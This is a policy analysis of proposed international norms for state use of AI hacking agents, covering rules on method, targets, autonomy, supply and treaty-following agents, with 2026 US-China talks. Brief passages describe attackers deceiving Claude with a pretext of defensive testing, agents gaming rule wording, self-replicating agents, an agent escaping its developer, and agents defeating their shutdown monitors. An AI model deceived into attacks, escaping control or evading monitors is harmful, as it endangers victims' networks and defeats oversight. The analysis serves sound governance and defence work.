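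An older case concerns a private company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and forests in Washington State in the first half of the twentieth century. In 1938 an arbitration tribunal ordered Canada to pay $78,000 in addition to an earlier settlement, and in 1941 it held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. By analogy, the United States might have to prevent repeated, serious harm abroad from American AI agents. The analogy is limited because Canada had agreed to the arbitration and both governments had known about the smoke for years.

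How far the duty extends also depends on where the model runs. The case of OpenAI's models resembles the smelter because they started inside the company's own systems. When hackers rent a model from an American company, as the Chinese group did in 2025, part of the operation may take place in American data centres, so the duty could cover the American government if it knew about the hacking and ignored it. If an attacker in a third country downloads a Chinese model and runs it on his own machine, China's only connection is that a company there published the model. No international court has treated publishing software as letting someone use a state's territory for an attack.

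## Replacement norms that scholars and officials propose

Hackers used to need months to study a target, and the longer they stayed inside a network, the more they risked exposure. *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), by Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that this trade-off limited even the most aggressive countries and that AI agents may remove it. According to *In Foreign Affairs*, IAPS's summary of the essay, they want governments to agree on new international norms before it is too late.

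Norms here are voluntary commitments. Breaking one does not in itself violate international law, so the victim state may respond only with retorsion unless the conduct also breached a legal rule. If states wrote the same commitment into a treaty, the victim could also respond to a breach with countermeasures. The existing norms, the eleven UN norms of 2015, do not mention AI agents or limit how many operations a state may run.

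The strict sovereignty rule and accumulation of events would apply existing law more broadly, while the proposals below would add to it. The proposals differ in whether they limit an operation's method, its target, the software's autonomy, the supply of tools, or the agent's built-in behaviour. They can be compared by whether each norm would cover 10,000 small operations as well as one large one, whether outsiders could detect a breach, what each state would give up, and what response the norm would permit.

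### Limits on method

Adams, a computer security researcher, and three co-authors set out the fullest list of rules on method. Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021), in *Responsible Cyber Offense*, accept that states will keep hacking each other and ask them to do it carefully. Their rules would require a state to:

- test its exploits and malware on simulated networks before using them;
- choose targets individually, instead of breaking into every vulnerable machine;
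- stay out of protected systems such as medical devices at every stage, even as stepping stones to another target;
- give self-spreading malware firm boundaries and a kill switch, and make it check where it is before it acts;
- secure every backdoor so that criminals cannot use it;
- log what its operators do and place them under political oversight.

They prefer these rules to a ban on all attacks through software suppliers. They argue that Russia has no reason to give up such a useful way in, because it has no reason to believe the United States would do the same.

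*Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), from the German think tank Interface, proposes seven "red flags" that should prompt a firm response from the victim: physical injury or death, widespread psychological harm, interference in domestic politics, physical destruction, preparations to disrupt civilian services, preparations for a military conflict, and lack or loss of control. The last concerns method and covers worms without reliable kill switches, unreviewed AI-written code, and unsupervised contractors. Interface adds that competition between contractors can drive up activity, and that the volume of operations can itself be irresponsible. Few other proposals treat quantity as a wrong in its own right, but Interface does not say how many operations are too many.

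Rules on method would therefore permit 10,000 intrusions if each were done carefully. In 2021 the need for care still roughly limited scale, because it took skilled people's time. AI agents could study every target, give each backdoor its own strong password and delete the backdoor afterwards. No investigator has reported a mass campaign run that carefully, and the AI tools in wide use in 2026 are easy to notice. But a state that wanted to spy on thousands of organisations while complying with the rules could do so more cheaply than before.

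Outsiders can detect some breaches of these norms. An open backdoor with its password written into the code stays on the victim's server for anyone to examine. Outsiders can't see whether the attacker tested its malware or a minister approved the operation. Adams and colleagues would judge each hacking group on its record over time, since one mistake proves little.

Intelligence services that already work carefully would give up almost nothing under the rules that Adams and colleagues propose. They describe SolarWinds as a case of "somewhat responsible hacking", so their rules would not restrict such operations. They speak of "codes of honor among spies", but a country that suffers many intrusions and carries out few might reasonably suspect that the large cyber powers had written the code for their own convenience.

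The authors also address the objection that governments that shelter criminal hackers have no interest in limiting damage. They reply that sloppy operations can provoke the target into escalating and turn other countries against the culprit. They also think that clear standards would make American protests more credible than objecting to every Russian phishing email would. The reply is convincing for accidents, which hurt everyone, but weaker for a government that wants disorder.

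Once investigators are confident enough about who was responsible, Interface offers many possible responses, from public statements, sanctions and indictments to disabling the attacker's malware before it does harm and, in extreme cases, using force where the law allows it. Some of these go further than a voluntary norm can justify. Most governments that have published a position say that disabling a server abroad may violate sovereignty, so the victim would need to show an earlier breach of law, and careless spying often doesn't qualify.

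### Limits on targets

Under one of the 2015 norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure in ways that break international law. The norm adds little to existing law and lets each government decide which infrastructure is critical. Interface points out that Germany's legal definition covers only some hospitals, so an attack on a smaller one might fall outside the norm even if patients died. A usable rule would have to list the protected services, however national law classifies them.

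Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, by Kraprayoon and his colleague Shaun Ee, proposes two commitments about highly autonomous agents. States would pledge never to use them against systems that control nuclear weapons, and would affirm that existing norms protecting infrastructure and civilians apply to these agents. The nuclear pledge is meant to prevent an accident. An agent that spread too far, or that the victim wrongly thought was targeting its nuclear command, could cause a crisis before anyone had time to explain.

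In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) want the European Union to campaign for similar red lines that explicitly name hospitals. They think this will work only if Europe can credibly deter attackers, and they doubt it currently can.

A rule about targets handles small operations well, because each intrusion into a listed system is a separate breach. The rule does not cover unlisted systems, so a state could still enter 10,000 town councils, universities and small companies without breaking it.

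Kraprayoon and Ee's definition of the agent could create another gap. It covers systems that can do at least what now takes roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and a million dollars, so it might not cover a swarm of simpler agents that each break into one clinic. Their second commitment avoids this problem because the existing norms already apply to hackers of any ability.

Another drawback of banning only "autonomous" attacks is that a victim may never learn whether a person gave the order, even when it can establish that an attack shut down its water pumps. In *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues also expect defenders' ability to detect the new agents to fall behind. A rule that forbade the attack whoever or whatever carried it out would be easier to enforce.

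States would also have to decide whether the rule forbids entering a protected system or only damaging it. Interface would treat lasting access to a power grid as a red flag even if the intruder has done nothing yet. It concedes that victims often can't tell spying from preparation for sabotage, and that an intruder's purpose can change quickly. It would look for technical signs of intent that a victim can find in its own network, such as malware built for industrial machinery, a design that lets its operators add data-wiping functions, or a way to activate many copies at once.

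In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) make the strongest case against relying on prohibition. They fear military agents that copy themselves across many computers and repair their own network when defenders remove part of it. They still reject a ban as the main answer. Offensive software is cheap and easy to deny, and a state that showed inspectors the flaws it exploits would make those flaws useless. Code also spreads in a way that nuclear material does not, and the rogue states and criminals most willing to take risks would ignore the ban. They add, without offering evidence, that a ban might make defenders complacent.

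They would rather keep such agents from spreading, develop ways to disable them, and make infrastructure able to run without computers. A water company, for instance, could separate its control network from its office network and keep its manual valves working.

Kraprayoon and Ee agree that states would not accept a blanket prohibition, but argue that narrower commitments can still reduce the danger. A pledge about targets also avoids part of the verification problem, because nobody has to inspect the agent to see what it attacked. In a modest precedent, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

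Small powers might lose the most from a ban on preparing attacks on power grids in peacetime. Dubber and Lazar think some of them will want a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government, because they can't afford nuclear weapons. Large powers would give up the option of preparing attacks on each other's grids. The permitted response to a violation depends mostly on existing law. Cutting off a city's electricity might already be a use of force, while dormant access to the grid would usually justify only protests, sanctions and removing the intruder.

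### Limits on autonomy

Other proposals would let states use AI agents but require them to keep the agents identifiable, bounded and recallable.

An agent is identifiable if someone can establish whose it is. In January 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted more than 1.5 million agent accounts. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that about 17,000 people were behind them, an average of nearly ninety agents each. Csernatoni and Pawlak also mention proposals to give agents cryptographic identities (digital signatures that others can check) and to keep records of what agents do.

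A spy agency would not deploy an AI agent that openly identified its owner, but it could give the agent a secret mark that only the agency could prove was its own. If the agent got out of control, the agency could reveal the mark, so that its government could credibly say the intrusion was a mistake and explain how to stop it. A government could not use the mark to prove its innocence, because it could also own unmarked agents.

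A bounded agent works only on specified networks, for a limited time and with a limited budget. The time limit matters most if the agent can copy itself. If every copy makes one more each day, one agent becomes 128 after a week and, if nothing stops it, more than a billion after 30 days. If every copy inherits a seven-day expiry date that only its owner can renew, the growth ends at 128. Such a limit does little against quick damage, since attackers in 2026 completed a mass theft of passwords in under six hours.

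A recallable agent is one its owner can stop. This is hard to combine with secrecy, because an agent hiding in a foreign network may have no regular contact with its owner, and an enemy who discovered the stop command could use it. In principle, the command could be made to work only for the owner, like the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, which only the holder of a particular cryptographic key could use. But an engineer discovered that backdoor within weeks in 2024, so an agency could not count on keeping its own stop command hidden. The agent could also carry a separate monitoring program that shut it down when it behaved strangely, although an agent built to defeat security software might defeat that too.

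Kraprayoon and Ee propose requiring approval at the highest levels of the American government for high-risk offensive operations, with a written risk assessment, as for covert action. Csernatoni and Pawlak also want political approval, so that commanders and AI companies do not decide alone. They would require organisations that use agents to record the agents' actions, report failures and suspend any agent whose behaviour changes. The EU's AI Act would not impose such duties on an intelligence agency, because it does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes.

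Approval rules work better for one large operation than for 10,000 small ones, because a president could approve the whole campaign in a single order. Requiring a person to review each intrusion would not make the campaign as expensive as it used to be. At ten minutes each, 10,000 reviews would take about 1,700 hours, or a year's work for one person. Even if each review took a full working day, fewer than 50 people could finish them in a year. To limit the number of operations through human approval, a state would have to cap how many each order could cover.

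Rules that require approvals or kill switches depend heavily on each government policing itself, because outsiders would rarely see a breach. A victim can't inspect the attacker's approval forms, and a missing kill switch becomes obvious only when the owner needs it.

One objection to such limits is that open societies would adopt them while their rivals did not. *The Lawful Losers*, an article on the United States, Britain and Germany, argues more generally that legal oversight and transparency weaken democracies' ability to deter attacks in cyberspace. Approval takes time, and an agent that must stay in contact with its owner is easier to find. But these limits also protect the state that adopts them. NotPetya, the malware blamed on Russia, damaged Russian companies too, so a government has reason to want a weapon it can switch off even if its rivals don't adopt the same limits. *The Lawful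 Losers* also recommends promoting global norms alongside stronger resilience.

None of these proposals clearly specifies how a victim may respond when another state's agent escapes. Tying the response to what the owner did next would be sensible. If the owner warned the victim at once and supplied the stop command, the victim could ask for compensation. Keeping quiet could be a breach of due diligence, at least for governments that accept that duty as binding.

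### Duties on developers and sellers

A state can also try to limit who gets the tools. Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024, after years of scandals over governments using spyware bought from companies against journalists and opposition politicians. The process brings together states, companies and researchers to discuss the market in commercial hacking tools and services. In April 2025 more than 20 governments endorsed a voluntary code of practice for states.

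The code is based on accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. Precision means that developers and users should avoid unintended or unlawful effects. Governments that endorse the code agree, among other things, to regulate the trade under national law, control exports, favor responsible vendors in their own purchasing, and support victims. A ministry buying an AI hacking agent could apply the code by asking the vendor how the agent chooses targets and who else has bought it.

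The code was designed for companies that sell tools, so it does little about free ones such as ARTEX. Under another of the 2015 UN norms, states should try to prevent the spread of malicious software. That norm doesn't distinguish between free and paid tools, but it gives no guidance on what states should do once anyone can download the software.

Dubber and Lazar focus on the most dangerous systems. They would forbid governments to give military AI agents to proxies, who may lack the discipline to contain them. They would also have researchers weigh the risks before publishing a model's weights or training code, and perhaps release them in stages or only to trusted partners. They cite the Shadow Brokers, a group that published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Within months, the makers of WannaCry and NotPetya were using one of the tools in outbreaks that did more than $14 billion of damage.

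AI companies have voluntarily tried staged release. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, to a group of firms that maintain important software. In June it admitted another 150 organisations in 15 countries. Such restrictions probably give defenders months rather than years to prepare, because open models have closely followed the leading closed ones.

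Csernatoni and Pawlak look beyond AI developers to other suppliers. Large campaigns need rented models, cloud computing, hosting and often payment services, and each supplier could check its customers and cut off hostile ones. Governments would have to decide who may obtain high-risk access and give suppliers legal authority to act.

Unlike most rules, supply rules take effect before an attack, so the number of operations matters less. Closing one account can stop 10,000 intrusions that depend on it. Supply rules fail if attackers use stolen access keys or run a downloaded model on their own machines. Outsiders can see when someone publishes a tool and can often find out about a sale, but a quiet transfer from an intelligence agency to a criminal group is much harder to detect.

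The burden would fall mainly on companies, researchers and security testers, who also use free tools. A government could respond to a breach without proving who ordered any particular attack. In 2021 the United States used a form of retorsion when it restricted exports to NSO Group, an Israeli company whose Pegasus spyware had turned up on the phones of journalists and officials.

Governments can undermine such duties when the customer is their own military. In February 2026 the US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous lethal targeting or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI received a military contract within hours. Neither refused use concerned hacking, but Csernatoni and Pawlak reasonably conclude that other countries can't rely on an American company's safeguards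 to restrain the American government. The best reply is that supply rules were always more likely to restrain criminals, proxies and weaker states, which are also the groups whose abilities AI has increased most.

### Agents built to follow treaties

Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi proposed in 2025 that states should build treaty compliance into AI agents. A treaty-following agent would normally obey its operator but refuse any action that broke a particular treaty. It would interpret the treaty by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose. This builds on a broader proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others for AI agents that obey the law even when their users tell them not to.

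Suppose a treaty forbade AI agents to alter data on hospital computers. An agent that entered a city's network would have to identify the hospital's computers and leave their data unchanged, even if its operator had ordered it to delete everything.

Scale would not weaken this kind of rule, because every agent would check every step. A treaty could set limits that human officials would struggle to apply, such as a maximum number of organisations that one state's agents could enter in another country each year. The agents could share a running count and stop at the limit. No other proposal here would limit 10,000 small operations as directly. States would still have to agree on the number, which would mean admitting that they spy on each other.

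A treaty-following agent can be wrong about the facts. The hackers who used Claude in 2025 persuaded it that they were running defensive tests, and an operator could tell a treaty-following agent that a real hospital was a simulation. Training may also produce agents that follow the wording of a rule but miss its purpose, as Csernatoni and Pawlak describe in agents that learn by pursuing rewards. Treaties with narrow factual terms would suit agents best. "Do not change data on a hospital's computers" leaves less room for error than "do not coerce another state", a rule whose meaning governments dispute.

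Verification is harder still, because an intelligence agency could show inspectors a compliant agent and send out a different one. Built-in compliance would do little to stop deliberate cheating, since a government could remove the safeguard. It would help a government that means to comply but worries about its contractors, careless officers or the agent's own mistakes. That government would give up the option of breaking the treaty in an emergency. Because the commitment would be a treaty, a breach would entitle the injured state to take countermeasures.

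### One mass intrusion under each proposal

The Microsoft Exchange campaign of 2021 is a good test because investigators know a lot about it. According to Adams and colleagues, the hackers left poorly protected backdoors on hundreds of thousands of servers. The second column below describes a hypothetical campaign with the same number of break-ins, carried out by AI agents that choose their targets, secure their backdoors and remove them afterwards.

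| Limit on | Exchange campaign, 2021 | A careful version with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Clear breach | Probably allowed, unless volume alone counts |
| Target | Breach only on protected servers, and only if the rule bans access | The same, and agents could avoid those servers |
| Autonomy | Little effect, since people ran fairly simple automatic tools | Allowed if the agents have limits and someone approved the campaign |
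| Supply | Little effect, since the hackers had their own tools | Slower if the agents need a rented model |
| Agent design | Does not apply | Allowed unless a treaty limits spying or numbers |

Adams and colleagues' rules work well against the campaign they had in mind. Interface lists the backdoors abandoned in that campaign as an example of lost control. A more careful version of the campaign would breach far fewer of the proposed rules. Victims would be better off because criminals would have less chance to follow the hackers in, but the state would still steal at least as much data.

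To forbid careful operations, states would have to limit either access or the number of intrusions. The strict sovereignty rule limits access. A limit on number would require a way to count intrusions, and a victim that discovered 300 would not know whether there had been 300 or 30,000.

Governments responded to the Exchange campaign without relying on any new rule. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a court order and removed backdoors from hundreds of computers in the United States. In July the American government and its allies publicly blamed China but did not sanction it for the campaign. A norm on method might have given them a clearer complaint, but it would not have made them more willing to accept the consequences of punishing a major trading partner.

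### What governments have accepted

The closest thing to a test of such a norm began in September 2015, when Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the advantage of its companies. The pledge restricted only spying for this purpose, regardless of the number of operations. The United States said it did not steal secrets for its companies, so it gave up little. China agreed after American officials had begun preparing sanctions.

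The results were mixed. FireEye, an American security company, reported in 2016 that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the commitment, and FireEye also cited Chinese military reforms, American indictments and public exposure as factors. By late 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. That December American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign against technology companies and others.

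The commitment had a practical weakness, because a victim can see that someone took its designs but not which company received them. The episode still shows that rivals can agree on a narrow limit when one of them faces a credible threat, though not that the limit caused the decline.

The main forum for a wider agreement is now the UN's Global Mechanism on the security of information technology, which began work in March 2026. It is permanent, open to every member state, and replaces a series of temporary groups. One of its thematic groups covers particular security problems, and the other covers helping countries improve their defences. Decisions need consensus, so the United States, Russia and China can each block a rule on AI agents. Smaller states have a regular chance to raise the subject, which they did not have in earlier groups of selected experts.

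American policy has meanwhile moved towards greater use of agents. The March 2026 cyber strategy calls for using them to "securely scale network defense and disruption". "Securely" suggests some concern for control, but the stated aim is scale. According to Just Security, the presidential memorandum behind the August programme for private companies does not exclude AI agents from the operations that companies may carry out. Washington could accept rules on secure backdoors or hospitals without changing this policy much, but a limit on the number of operations would contradict it.

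The United States and China have also talked directly. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, American officials wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* reported that they had also suggested asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information.

The U.S.-China summit produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

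An incident channel could serve some of the same purpose as making agents identifiable. If an agent escaped from one country into the other's networks, as OpenAI's models escaped into Hugging Face's, an early message could prevent mistaken retaliation without requiring the sender to admit breaking any rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that by mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

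Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had nevertheless agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports him saying that competition over AI would not affect the agreement.

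*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) observes that neither side has explained how the promise will work. Each side could seldom tell whether a person had taken part in the other's decisions, and Bessent did not say what involvement requires. An officer who spent a few minutes approving hours of an agent's work might satisfy it. Because the promise covers only "major" military operations, a government could keep it while its agents carried out 10,000 small intrusions that nobody approved, provided that no single one counted as major.
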